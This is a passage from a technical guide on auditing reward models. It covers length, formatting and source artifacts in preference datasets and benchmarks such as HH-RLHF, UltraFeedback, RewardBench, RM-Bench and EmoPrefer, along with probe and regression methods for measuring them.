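A correlation between length and preference doesn't show that the labels are wrong. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative, in which case annotators are right to prefer them. The results on padding are compatible with this. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, so people were rejecting extra words rather than extra content. Similarly, a list may be the best format for a set of instructions, so removing it could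 make the answer worse.

Tastes also differ between people. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 48 percentage points, but they estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A user profile that captures this preference would provide real signal.

Even a justified preference for length can become a problem when an optimiser exploits it. Singhal and colleagues trained a chatbot against their WebGPT reward model. When they compared its answers with earlier answers of similar length, only 2% of the increase in reward remained. They then trained another chatbot with a reward based on length alone. Simulated annotators preferred it to the original chatbot in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on the learned reward.

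A gain from a length feature may be valid for predicting votes on ordinary responses but misleading for RLHF. An auditor should check whether the gain holds among response pairs of similar length before calling it an artifact or a better measure of quality.

### How the choice of pairs changes the task

Many datasets start with several responses to each prompt and keep only two. The rule for choosing them affects how hard the pairs are. Suppose the quality of four responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, ratings measure it accurately and correlate at 0.3 with length, and one unit of quality equals one unit of Bradley-Terry score.

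| Pair kept from four responses | Average rating gap | Chance that a new annotator agrees at that gap | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 1.13 | 76% | 60% |
| Best and a random other | 1.37 | 80% | 62% |
| Best and worst | 2.06 | 89% | 67% |

Pairing only the best and worst responses makes the better one easier to identify, but it also strengthens the length artifact. A rule that picks the longer response becomes 7 points more accurate, although the raters' preference for length hasn't changed. An accuracy gain on these pairs may therefore shrink on randomly chosen pairs.

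The binarized version of UltraFeedback pairs the best of four responses with one of the other three at random, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains. Magpie pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tries to optimise the rule for choosing pairs and compares rules by the reward models they produce. Test sets can therefore differ greatly in difficulty even when they use the same prompts and the same kind of judge.

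If one chatbot usually beats another, a reward model can predict preferences well by recognising which of them wrote each response. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators received the same instructions. Pairs in PRISM, which draws responses from 21 chatbots, differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment uses one chatbot, prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and its pairs differ mainly in content.

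RLCD is an extreme case because nobody judged its responses. The rejected ones came from prompts such as a request for unhelpful output, so the label records which prompt the model received. This may be why reward models reach 80% accuracy on it. HH-Golden has a similar weakness because it keeps the prompts from HH-RLHF but replaces the chosen responses with higher-quality ones, according to *PLC-DPO* (2026). A reward model can then separate old chatbot prose from new without judging the answer.

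Almost any stylistic feature can help identify the source of a response, including length, formatting counts and stock refusal phrases. The probability a particular language model assigns to the text would be especially informative, because chatbots tend to assign high probability to their own writing.

### Labels from an AI judge

When a language model supplies the labels, its biases affect which response is marked correct. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emoji in 86.8% of Zhang and colleagues' test pairs and the version with a link in 87.3%. They found no such preferences in human votes. A feature that counts emoji could therefore help predict GPT-4 Turbo's labels without helping to predict human ones.

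These preferences may be weaker when the judge is told to rate specific qualities separately. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gives an overall verdict, preferred responses are 36% longer on average. In UltraFeedback, where it rates helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, they are 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the separate ratings make GPT-4 less sensitive to format. The datasets also use different prompts and chatbots, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

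Some labels in the binarized version of UltraFeedback conflict with GPT-4's ratings of individual qualities because the labels are based on an overall score instead. *MAPES* (2026) removed pairs with missing ratings, pairs whose chosen response had a lower rating than the rejected one, and very long pairs. Its appendix gives the number of remaining pairs as 36,000 of 55,000 in one place and 43,080 in another, so it doesn't establish how common the conflicts are.

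A dataset's labels can also change while its name stays the same. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabelled the binarized UltraFeedback pairs with PairRM, a different preference model. An auditor should confirm which labels a paper used before comparing the accuracy it reports with other results.

A reward model's disagreement with a dataset's labels is weak evidence that the labels are wrong. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used FsfairX to check several datasets and found that it agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in UltraFeedback and in a dataset from the HelpSteer family. They describe this check as independent, but Zhang and colleagues report that FsfairX was trained on a mixture that includes UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It also chose the version with bold text in 95.5% of their test pairs. Some of the disagreements are probably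 FsfairX's own mistakes.

### Five datasets and their documented problems

HH-RLHF combines two tasks. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) explains that crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in about 73% of the data. In the rest, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which became the rejected response. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the replies chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, because they refused or explained the harm, while 44.5% were unhelpful or nonsensical and 43.7% were harmful but better than the alternative.

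These results give further reason to doubt the refusal feature in Case A, which counts nearly three-quarters of all responses as refusals. Even if every reply in the harmlessness data were a refusal, about 62% of replies to ordinary requests for help would also have to be refusals for that share to be correct.

The toxicity feature could plausibly help on the harmlessness pairs, since workers were judging something close to what a toxicity classifier measures. But toxicity alone raised overall accuracy by 6 points. If the test set has the same mix of pairs and the whole gain came from the harmlessness pairs, accuracy on those pairs must have risen by about 22 points, from 72% to 94%. That is well above any plausible ceiling set by annotator agreement, so some of the gain must come from the helpfulness pairs, where it is harder to explain.

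Refusals can also have opposite effects in different datasets. With length held constant, Movva and colleagues found that complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 14 points in HH-RLHF. In Arena votes, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. A refusal feature trained on one dataset could therefore reduce accuracy on the other.

The length and format measurements above come from other datasets, so they can't replace new measurements on OASST1 and HelpSteer2. The table lists what is known about all five datasets.

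| Dataset | Who labelled it | How the pairs were formed | Documented artifacts and errors | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, who also wrote the prompts | Two replies from the same chatbot or different ones, all from one family (Chehbouni and colleagues; Shen and colleagues) | 43.7% of sampled "harmless" choices are harmful (Chehbouni and colleagues); signs of noisy labels (Shen and colleagues) | HH-Golden replaces the chosen replies and adds a source artifact (*PLC-DPO*) |
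| OASST1 | Volunteers | People wrote the replies (Shen and colleagues); Case B uses the two most distinct | Wide gaps between replies make pairs easier and can magnify a taste for length | A subset without 307 examples longer than 5,000 characters (Lee and colleagues) |
| HelpSteer2 | Several human annotators per response | The response with the higher helpfulness rating wins | FsfairX agrees with only 70–80% of labels in a dataset from the same family (Djuhera and colleagues) | A subset without 241 examples longer than 10,000 characters (Lee and colleagues) |
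| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | The best of four chatbot responses against a random other (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*) | Chosen responses average 13% more words, a relative difference (Zhang and colleagues); missing and conflicting ratings (*MAPES*) | A filtered version without those pairs (*MAPES*); a version relabelled by PairRM (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*) |
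| Arena votes | Users, in their own conversations | Responses from more than 70 chatbots (Zhang and colleagues) | Chosen responses average 20% more words, a relative difference (Zhang and colleagues); votes favour Markdown and punish refusals (Movva and colleagues) | A version with up to 1,000 labels reversed where users had voted against safe refusals (Movva and colleagues) |

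## Known artifacts in reward model benchmarks

Most benchmark builders decide which response is right before any reward model scores it. They pair a correct program with a buggy one, or a refusal with a harmful answer, and check at least a sample by hand. This avoids much of the annotator disagreement that limits accuracy on datasets like HH-RLHF. But the right and wrong responses often come from different writers or instructions, so an added feature can detect that difference instead of quality.

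### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench mostly from existing test sets.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong chatbot, or highly rated | From a weak chatbot, or poorly rated | Recognising the source |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often answers a slightly different instruction | Few, because styles are similar |
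| Safety, harmful requests | 490 | Refusal or other harmless reply | Harmful answer | Refusal phrases |
| Safety, harmless requests | 250 | Helpful answer | Refusal | Absence of refusal phrases |
| Reasoning, code | 984 | Correct program | Buggy program | Very few, because often only one or two tokens differ |
| Reasoning, maths | 447 | Reference solution written by a person | Wrong solution from a version of GPT-4 | Human or machine style |

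Lambert and colleagues aimed for chosen responses that were no longer than the rejected ones, so that length would not reveal the label. For one Chat subset they picked two chatbots with almost the same average answer length, 1,790 characters for Llama 2 Chat 70B and 1,774 for Guanaco 13B. A feature that makes a reward model prefer longer answers should not improve accuracy there. But Llama wrote every chosen response in that subset, so a reward model that recognises Llama's style can get every pair right. The same is true of two other Chat subsets, where one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones.

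In the Safety section, a rule that always prefers the refusal would score about 66%. Real models can be similarly one-sided. UltraRM-13b preferred the helpful answer on 94.8% of the harmless requests but the refusal on only 18% of one set of dangerous ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 41.6% on the same harmless requests and 93% on the dangerous ones. Adding a refusal feature could move a model from UltraRM's pattern to Qwen's, so a gain on harmful requests is hard to interpret without the result on harmless ones.

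The maths pairs have the most serious artifact. A person wrote every chosen solution and a language model wrote every rejected one, so a model could label all 447 pairs correctly without checking any calculations. The RewardMATH paper, which introduced a later benchmark with more than two solutions per problem, criticised this mismatch. Lambert and colleagues themselves warn that the formats in the reasoning section may contain spurious cues.

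This artifact could explain much of the largest gain in Case B. Suppose a reward model always prefers the machine-written solution in the maths pairs, which make up 15% of RewardBench's 2,985 items, and guesses on everything else. It would score 42.5%. If an added feature made it prefer the human-written solution instead, its score would rise to 57.5%, a gain of 15 points with no improvement in judging mathematics. GazeReward's Mistral model went from 41.2% to about 60%. The similarity doesn't prove that this happened, but accuracy on the maths pairs alone would show whether it did. By contrast, a large gain on code pairs that differ by one token would be surprising, because the predicted gaze for the two programs should be almost identical.

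### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased messages that people had sent to chatbots, and checked them for overlap with twenty common evaluations. New prompts reduce the risk of the contamination found with the first RewardBench.

Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Much of that drop could come from the format, since five of the six subsets offer one correct response among four. Luce's choice rule extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. If a model has pairwise accuracy $p$ against each of three equally tempting wrong responses, the rule gives the probability of picking the right one as

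$$q=\frac{p}{p+3(1-p)}.$$

A pairwise accuracy of 90% then becomes 75%. The format also enlarges gains. The best model in Case A improved from 72% to 83% on pairs, which under this formula would be 46% to 62% on sets of four, a gain of 16 points instead of 11. An auditor shouldn't compare gains on the two benchmarks without first converting them in a similar way.

The way each subset gets its wrong responses determines which shortcuts it leaves open:

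- Focus has one answer to the user's prompt and three answers to altered versions of it, which a language model wrote. A measure of prompt-response similarity, like the one in Case A, could detect the mismatch directly.
- Safety has one response that declines the request, at least in part, and three that comply. A preference for refusals is therefore always right, and the subset can't reveal a model that refuses too much.
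- Factuality mixes natural mistakes with mistakes that a chatbot made on instruction. The natural ones proved harder for reward models to spot, which suggests that deliberate errors leave traces.
- Precise Instruction Following takes all four responses to a prompt from the same model. A program checks whether each response obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. Recognising the source is no help here.
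- Math has one correct and three incorrect solutions, all written by models, which removes the contrast between human and machine style. The solutions can still come from different models.
- Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the right answers.

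The source of a response matters partly because reward models favour responses from their own model family. *RewardBench 2* compared how reward models ranked responses from eight chatbots to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, an open model family, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the same pattern held for Llama and Qwen. The preference was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when the paper separated the reward models by training data.

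In an audit, the model with the added feature and the text-only baseline must share a base model. Otherwise, part of the gain may reflect which chatbots wrote the benchmark's correct answers. An added feature based on a language model's probabilities can introduce the same bias.

### Surface patterns in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched the benchmark for shortcuts automatically. They showed a language model examples without their labels and had it propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. They then tested whether each pattern was associated with right or wrong responses, and kept those that passed again on held-out data.

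They measured the strength of each association with an odds ratio. Suppose 100 prompts have four responses each, and 40 of the 400 responses contain an apology. If 30 of those 40 are correct, their odds of being correct are 30 to 10, or 3. Of the 360 responses without an apology, 70 are correct and 290 are wrong, so their odds are 0.24. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 0.24, or about 12. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds of being correct are the same with or without an apology.

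In the table, precision is the share of responses with the pattern that turned out as the pattern predicts.

| Subset | Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Wrong | 6.39 | 0.82 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Wrong | 6.11 | 0.81 |
| Safety | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal phrase | Correct | 161 | 1.00 |
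| Safety | Apology | Correct | 25.5 | 0.89 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Correct | 22.7 | 0.86 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Correct | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Ties | Response much longer than the prompt | Wrong | 2.00 | 0.84 |

The precision figures are easy to misread because their baselines differ. Outside Ties, three-quarters of the responses are wrong, so a pattern unrelated to correctness would predict wrong answers with a precision of 0.75 and correct ones with 0.25. The 0.47 for Markdown headings is therefore a bigger improvement over its baseline than the 0.82 for long responses in Focus. Length is still a strong cue in Focus, where its odds ratio and precision together imply that about 58% of responses with 300 words or fewer are correct, compared with 18% of longer ones.

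The odds ratio of 161 is large, but the pattern probably appears in few responses. A precision of 1.00 would make the raw ratio infinite, so the calculation must include a correction for the zero count, unless the precision is rounded. If the correction adds half a response to each count, as is common, and 30% of the Safety items were held out, the ratio would be consistent with 22 matches among 135 correct responses and none among 405 wrong ones. A feature that detected only this pattern would then help on roughly one Safety prompt in six. Apologies have a lower odds ratio but may well affect more prompts.

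The results for Ties need more caution. Ravuru and Srivastava found 195 significant patterns in this subset, which has only 102 prompts. One pattern is the presence of Harry Potter house names, which presumably comes from a single question with many listed responses. Responses to the same question aren't independent evidence, so the significance tests overstate how general these patterns are. In Precise Instruction Following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

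Length and formatting predict wrong answers in Focus, while headings predict right answers in Factuality. Adding a formatting feature could therefore raise accuracy on one subset and lower it on the other, leaving the average unchanged. *UNMASK* didn't test whether reward models use any of these patterns. In an experiment on a different task, its strongest pattern had an odds ratio of 10, yet removing it from the text had no significant effect on either of two trained classifiers. Auditors can use odds ratios to find possible shortcuts, but they have to test the reward model to find out whether it uses them.

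### RM-Bench's style grid

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate style from substance. It uses GPT-4o to write both the right and the wrong answer for most prompts, and includes three versions of each answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. For harmful requests, however, an uncensored Llama model wrote the wrong answers, so a reward model could still use differences between the two models' writing to identify the right answer.

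In one of their examples, a popular reward model gave a reward of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat that mentions quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but it still got 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives a three-by-three grid. The grid below is for a hypothetical reward model that adds 1 point to an answer's score for being right, 1 for detail and 1 for Markdown. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the score differences into accuracies.

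| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Right answer detailed | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Right answer with Markdown | 95% | 88% | 73% |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the richer style, and here it is 90%. Normal accuracy is the average on the diagonal, where the styles match, and here it is 73%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the richer style. It is only 42%, worse than guessing, even though correct content always raises the model's score.

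The grid helps an auditor because different kinds of improvement change it in different ways. The next table starts from the same hypothetical model.

| Effect of the added feature | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 73% | 42% | 69% |
| Doubles the bonus for style | 97% | 73% | 20% | 63% |
| Removes the bonus for style | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Raises the credit for content from 1 to 1.5 points | 94% | 82% | 54% | 77% |

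A feature that improves the model's judgment of content raises all three accuracies. One that only corrects a style bias raises hard accuracy by 31 points but lowers easy accuracy, so the average rises by less than 5 points. If a paper reports only hard accuracy, readers can't tell these two cases apart. A rule that always prefers the richer style would score 100%, 50% and 0%, which averages to 50%, so style alone can't raise the overall score.

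Answer lengths aren't perfectly balanced within each style. In the chat section, detailed right answers average 351 tokens and detailed wrong ones 406, possibly because adding an error also added text. A preference for short answers could therefore raise accuracy even on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. The averages are 500 and 504 in mathematics, and 628 and 623 in code, so those sections give a cleaner test of a length feature.

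### Personal preferences and Arena votes

The benchmarks above have the same correct answer for every user, so they can't measure whether a user profile helps. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 response pairs for that purpose. Each pair starts from a real user's question and a list of points that the user wants an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response using the list, and was instructed to avoid those points in the rejected one. The profile consists of up to ten related items from the user's history.

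In Ma and colleagues' study, five annotators rated every response from 1 to 5. Chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the user's wishes, depending on the topic, and rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. Rejected responses also scored lower on general quality, by about 0.3 to 0.5 on factuality and relevance and 0.4 to 0.7 on helpfulness. These differences contradict the study's conclusion that the responses differ only in personal fit.

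Reward models can detect some of the difference between chosen and rejected responses without a user profile. Gemini 3 Flash, shown no profiles, picked the chosen response in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic. If the responses differed only in how well they suited individual tastes, it should have scored about 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute the excess to overlap between what individual users want and what most people want. The quality gap between the responses may also contribute. To measure how much a profile helps, an auditor should subtract the model's accuracy without the profile from its accuracy with it. The profile may not help at all, since Ma and colleagues found that adding raw profiles to standard reward models made them worse.

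Ma and colleagues also checked whether style reveals the chosen response, and report no shortcut that a model could exploit. Other benchmark builders should do the same. A classifier that sees only style should do no better than chance at identifying the chosen response, and a reward model's accuracy should hold when another language model paraphrases both responses. These checks matter especially for *Personalized RewardBench*, because the two responses come from different instructions. But they can't detect differences in relevance or factuality, so an audit still needs a profile-free baseline.

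The user's history is a legitimate added feature, but the list of the user's wishes would leak the label.

The correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) compares right and wrong answers to problems from five existing tests, such as MATH. The other part uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, so it measures agreement with people's choices, including any preference for length and formatting.

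Progress on correctness may not carry over to PPE's human votes. Across 14 of the *RewardBench 2* team's reward models, published scores on RewardBench 2 and on the human votes have a correlation of only about 0.46. These models range from 49.8% to 72.6% on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5% to 63.5% on the human votes. The paper reports a correlation of 0.89, but that figure includes three more models deliberately made poor by training on reversed preferences.

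### Where models stand

A score means little without the name of the benchmark, as one of those 14 models shows. The model is based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and was trained on a mixture of two large preference datasets.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 88.9% |
| RewardBench 2 | 25% for most subsets | 72.6% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 70.1% |
| PPE, correctness | 50% for pairs | 64.6% |
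| PPE, human votes | 50% | 63.2% |

On the original RewardBench, ArmoRM led with 89.0% in June 2024, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model soon reached 94.3%. *RewardBench 2* suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark, because scores on the two versions agree less closely for outside models than for the paper's own models.

On RewardBench 2, a second-generation Skywork model with 8 billion parameters leads the published table with 84.1%. It scores 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, but only 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following. Adding a feature to this model can raise its Focus score by at most 1.6 points, so a lack of improvement there would be weak evidence against the feature.

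In October 2024, the best average on RM-Bench was about 70%, and a leading Skywork model had 46.6% hard accuracy. The strongest second-generation Skywork model has since beaten that average.

Gemini 3 Flash scores highest on *Personalized RewardBench*, from 72.4% on arts and entertainment to 75.9% on lifestyle. The second-generation Skywork models range from 61% to 72%. These results date from early 2026 or earlier, and current frontier models may do better.

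### Which benchmark suits which feature

A benchmark is a fair test of an added feature if the feature can't reveal the correct answer through an artifact of how the benchmark was built.

| Added feature | Suitable test | Test that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length or formatting | RM-Bench maths and code, with easy, normal and hard accuracy | Focus in RewardBench 2, where long and formatted answers are usually wrong |
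| Refusal or toxicity | Safety in RewardBench or RM-Bench, with harmful and harmless requests reported separately | Safety in RewardBench 2, where declining is always right |
| Prompt-response similarity | RM-Bench chat, where both answers address the same prompt | Focus in RewardBench 2, where wrong answers address altered prompts |
| Probability under a language model | Precise Instruction Following in RewardBench 2, with one source per prompt | Chat and maths in RewardBench, where the source often gives away the label |
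| Predicted gaze | RM-Bench maths and code, which balance length and style | Maths in RewardBench, with human solutions against machine solutions |
| Critiques | Factuality and Math in RewardBench 2, with critics that see no labels | PPE correctness, if the critic has trained on the underlying tests |
| User profiles | *Personalized RewardBench*, against the same model without a profile | Any benchmark with one correct answer for all users |

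Some of the suitable tests are small. Precise Instruction Following has 160 prompts, so each one is worth 0.6 points, and RM-Bench has 228 code prompts. PPE's human votes are the right test for the narrower claim that a feature helps predict what Arena users choose. A length feature could improve those predictions and still fail on RM-Bench.

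## Measuring how much surface cues predict on their own

An auditor can measure how much a surface cue matters on a particular test set by training a predictor on that cue alone, such as the lengths of the two responses or the names of the chatbots that wrote them. If this predictor scores 64% and the text-only baseline scores 66%, a reward model can do nearly as well as the baseline on that test without judging content, and a reported gain could come from better use of the same cue.

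### Training the probes

A logistic regression on the differences between two responses is enough. If responses A and B have lengths $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, a length probe predicts

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\sigma\left(w\,\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}\right).$$

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divide the difference in length between two responses by the sum of their lengths, because 500 and 520 tokens are roughly the same length, while 20 and 40 are very different. The result is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. Differences in the number of headings, list items and bold passages can be added to the probe in the same way. To include the source of each response, the probe needs one column per chatbot, with 1 if that chatbot wrote A, −1 if it wrote B, and 0 otherwise.

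The formula has no constant term, so swapping A and B reverses the prediction. The auditor still has to shuffle the order of the responses within each pair before fitting, because many datasets always store the chosen response first.

A response-only model is the reward model retrained in the same way but without the prompt. For HH-RLHF, this means deleting the whole shared conversation and keeping only the final replies. The auditor should train every probe on the same pairs as the full model and score it on the same test pairs.

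### Where the idea comes from

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined given another, the premise. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. For instance, workers often made a hypothesis false by adding a negation, so words like "nobody" predicted the label "false".

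They then split the test set into examples the classifier got right ("easy") and examples it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Deleting the easy examples from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because removing every false hypothesis that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended it for every new one. Hypotheses written by language models contain similar cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on those of other models than on SNLI. Synthetic preference datasets may share artifacts in the same way, so a gain that carries over from one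 to another doesn't necessarily reflect quality.

A probe's failure to predict the labels doesn't prove that the data are free of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hid each label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word identified the label alone, so classifiers given only one sentence could only guess, while a model given both could score 100%. Preference data can contain similar artifacts. In the Focus part of RewardBench 2, wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt, and an auditor can detect the mismatch only by comparing the response with the original prompt. An auditor should therefore also train a probe on word overlap between prompt and response.

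As with the odds ratios for RewardBench 2, a successful probe doesn't show that a reward model uses the cue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and edited the premises to change the correct label. Models given both premise and hypothesis still used the premise, even though their training data was full of artifacts. Ravuru and Srivastava edited surface cues out of inference examples and found that BERT relied on nine of ten cues, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six.

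### Reward models without the prompt

High response-only accuracy on preference pairs is weaker evidence of surface cues than high hypothesis-only accuracy is in natural language inference. A garbled response is bad whatever the prompt was, whereas whether a hypothesis is entailed depends on its premise. A response-only accuracy of 65% may therefore reflect a good deal of real difference in quality.

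Training does little to make reward models learn more than surface cues. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that most response pairs occur with only one prompt in the training data, so the loss can fall even if the model ignores prompts. They took a strong public reward model and replaced the prompts in two of its training sets with random others. The score differences between paired responses stayed centred on their original values.

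*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for mathematics with the question removed from their input. Across four test sets, a chatbot answered an average of 64.4% of questions correctly without a reward model. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, the average rose to 66.5% with the question included and 66.1% without it. But changing the numbers in the question altered the reward model's scores more than deleting the question did, so the model does use the question when it is included.

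Both experiments changed the input of a trained model, which tests what that model uses. Retraining without prompts measures how well a model can learn to predict preferences from the responses alone, and it avoids testing a model on a kind of input it wasn't trained on. For an added feature, the most informative design trains four models, one for each combination of including or omitting the prompt and the feature. If the feature raises accuracy by 8 points both with and without the prompt, it isn't helping the model judge whether the response fits the prompt.

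### The EmoPrefer audit

The most complete published audit of this kind is *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It concerns EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people watch a video and choose the more accurate of two written descriptions of the emotions in it. Different language models, here called generators, wrote the two descriptions. The paper tests on 1,625 of the 2,096 pairs in the benchmark's second version, leaving out the 471 that annotators had marked as equal.

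The main probe is a logistic regression on description lengths and generator names. The comparison judges are fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, some given only the descriptions and some given the video too. Every score comes from five-fold cross-validation with the same folds for all predictors.

The scores are weighted F1, not accuracy. The evaluator calculates F1 separately for pairs in which annotators preferred description 1 and pairs in which they preferred description 2, then averages the two scores, weighting each by its group's share of the pairs. The split is 1,000 to 625, so always choosing the more often preferred position would give 61.5% accuracy but a weighted F1 of only 46.9. Random guessing would give a weighted F1 of about 51.

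| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 length-matched pairs | 552 counter-stereotypical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length probe | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator probe | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator probe | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, 12 frames and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned judge, 16 frames and audio | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |
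| Fine-tuned judge, 8 frames, no audio | 67.0 | 65.0 | 27.4 |
| Audio-visual judge without fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

The probe scores 65.8 (95% confidence interval 63.2 to 68.2) without access to the text or video, and the audio-visual judge with 12 frames scores 66.8 (64.4 to 69.1). The judges don't receive the generators' names but could infer them from the wording, since a simple word-based classifier identified which of the seven generators wrote a description with 99.5% accuracy.

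The generators' names help predict the labels because win rates range from 32% to 79% across generators. A rule that always picks the generator with the better record in the training folds agrees with 66% of the labels. Yang and colleagues shuffled the names relative to the labels and refitted the generator probe. Its score fell from 65.5 to 47.3, close to the score from always choosing the more popular position. Swapping the two names at test time changed 45% of the combined probe's decisions, while swapping the lengths changed 32%.

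The length-matched slice contains pairs of descriptions whose lengths differ by less than 15% of the longer one. The probe and the judges score almost as well on this slice as on the full set, so length explains little of their success. The slice also shows no detectable benefit from the video. The text-only judge was right and the 12-frame judge wrong on 38 pairs, and the reverse was true on 37. With so few pairs, the comparison can't rule out a gain of about 5 points.

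The counter-stereotypical slice contains the 552 pairs in which the annotator preferred the generator with the worse record. The fine-tuned text judge picked the generator with the better record on 79.7% of these pairs, and the 12-frame judge did so on 73.0%. The 12-frame judge therefore got about 37 more of them right. Since the two judges' overall scores are almost the same, the 12-frame judge must have got about as many more wrong on the remaining pairs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that the difference in accuracy between a judge and a simple predictor equals the judge's gains minus its losses, so an auditor should report both.

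Yang and colleagues interpret scores far below 50% on this slice as a bias towards the generator's style. Label noise could produce much of this pattern, because each pair has only one annotator and the slice contains only pairs where the label goes against the generators' records. Suppose most people would prefer the generator with the better record on 85% of pairs, and each label matches the majority view 73% of the time. The labels would then follow the record on 66% of pairs, as they do in EmoPrefer, and a judge that always predicted the majority view would score only 32% on the slice. Comparing two models on such a slice is therefore safer than comparing one model with 50%.

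To look for a signal beyond style, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model with separate outputs for content, length and generator record. A penalty discouraged the content output from correlating with the other two cues. Used alone, the content output scored 50.5 with text and 46.2 with video. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that removing style may also remove legitimate signals of quality. A generator that wins 79% of its comparisons may describe emotions better, in which case the penalty discourages the model from using a real difference in quality. The audit shows that a predictor can match fine-tuned judges on EmoPrefer without checking either description against the video, but it doesn't show that the annotators chose by style.

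In the first version of the dataset, no slice can separate the length cue from the generator cue, because only one pair is length-matched. This version has only two generators, and probes on length alone and generator alone each score 79.7.

### Testing the added feature with a regression

A probe on the added feature alone shows how well it predicts the label, but a length feature or a disguised length feature would pass that test on many datasets. A regression can measure what the feature adds to the baseline. For each pair, let $\Delta s$, $\Delta\ell$ and $\Delta f$ be the differences between responses A and B in the text-only baseline's score, in length and in the added feature. The auditor fits

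$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ preferred})}{P(B\text{ preferred})}=a\,\Delta s+b\,\Delta\ell+c\,\Delta f$$

on pairs that the baseline did not train on. Scaling $\Delta\ell$ and $\Delta f$ to a standard deviation of 1 makes their coefficients comparable.

- The coefficient $a$ should be near 1 when the baseline score is the only input, because a difference in Bradley-Terry scores already is a log-odds. A value well below 1 means the baseline is overconfident.
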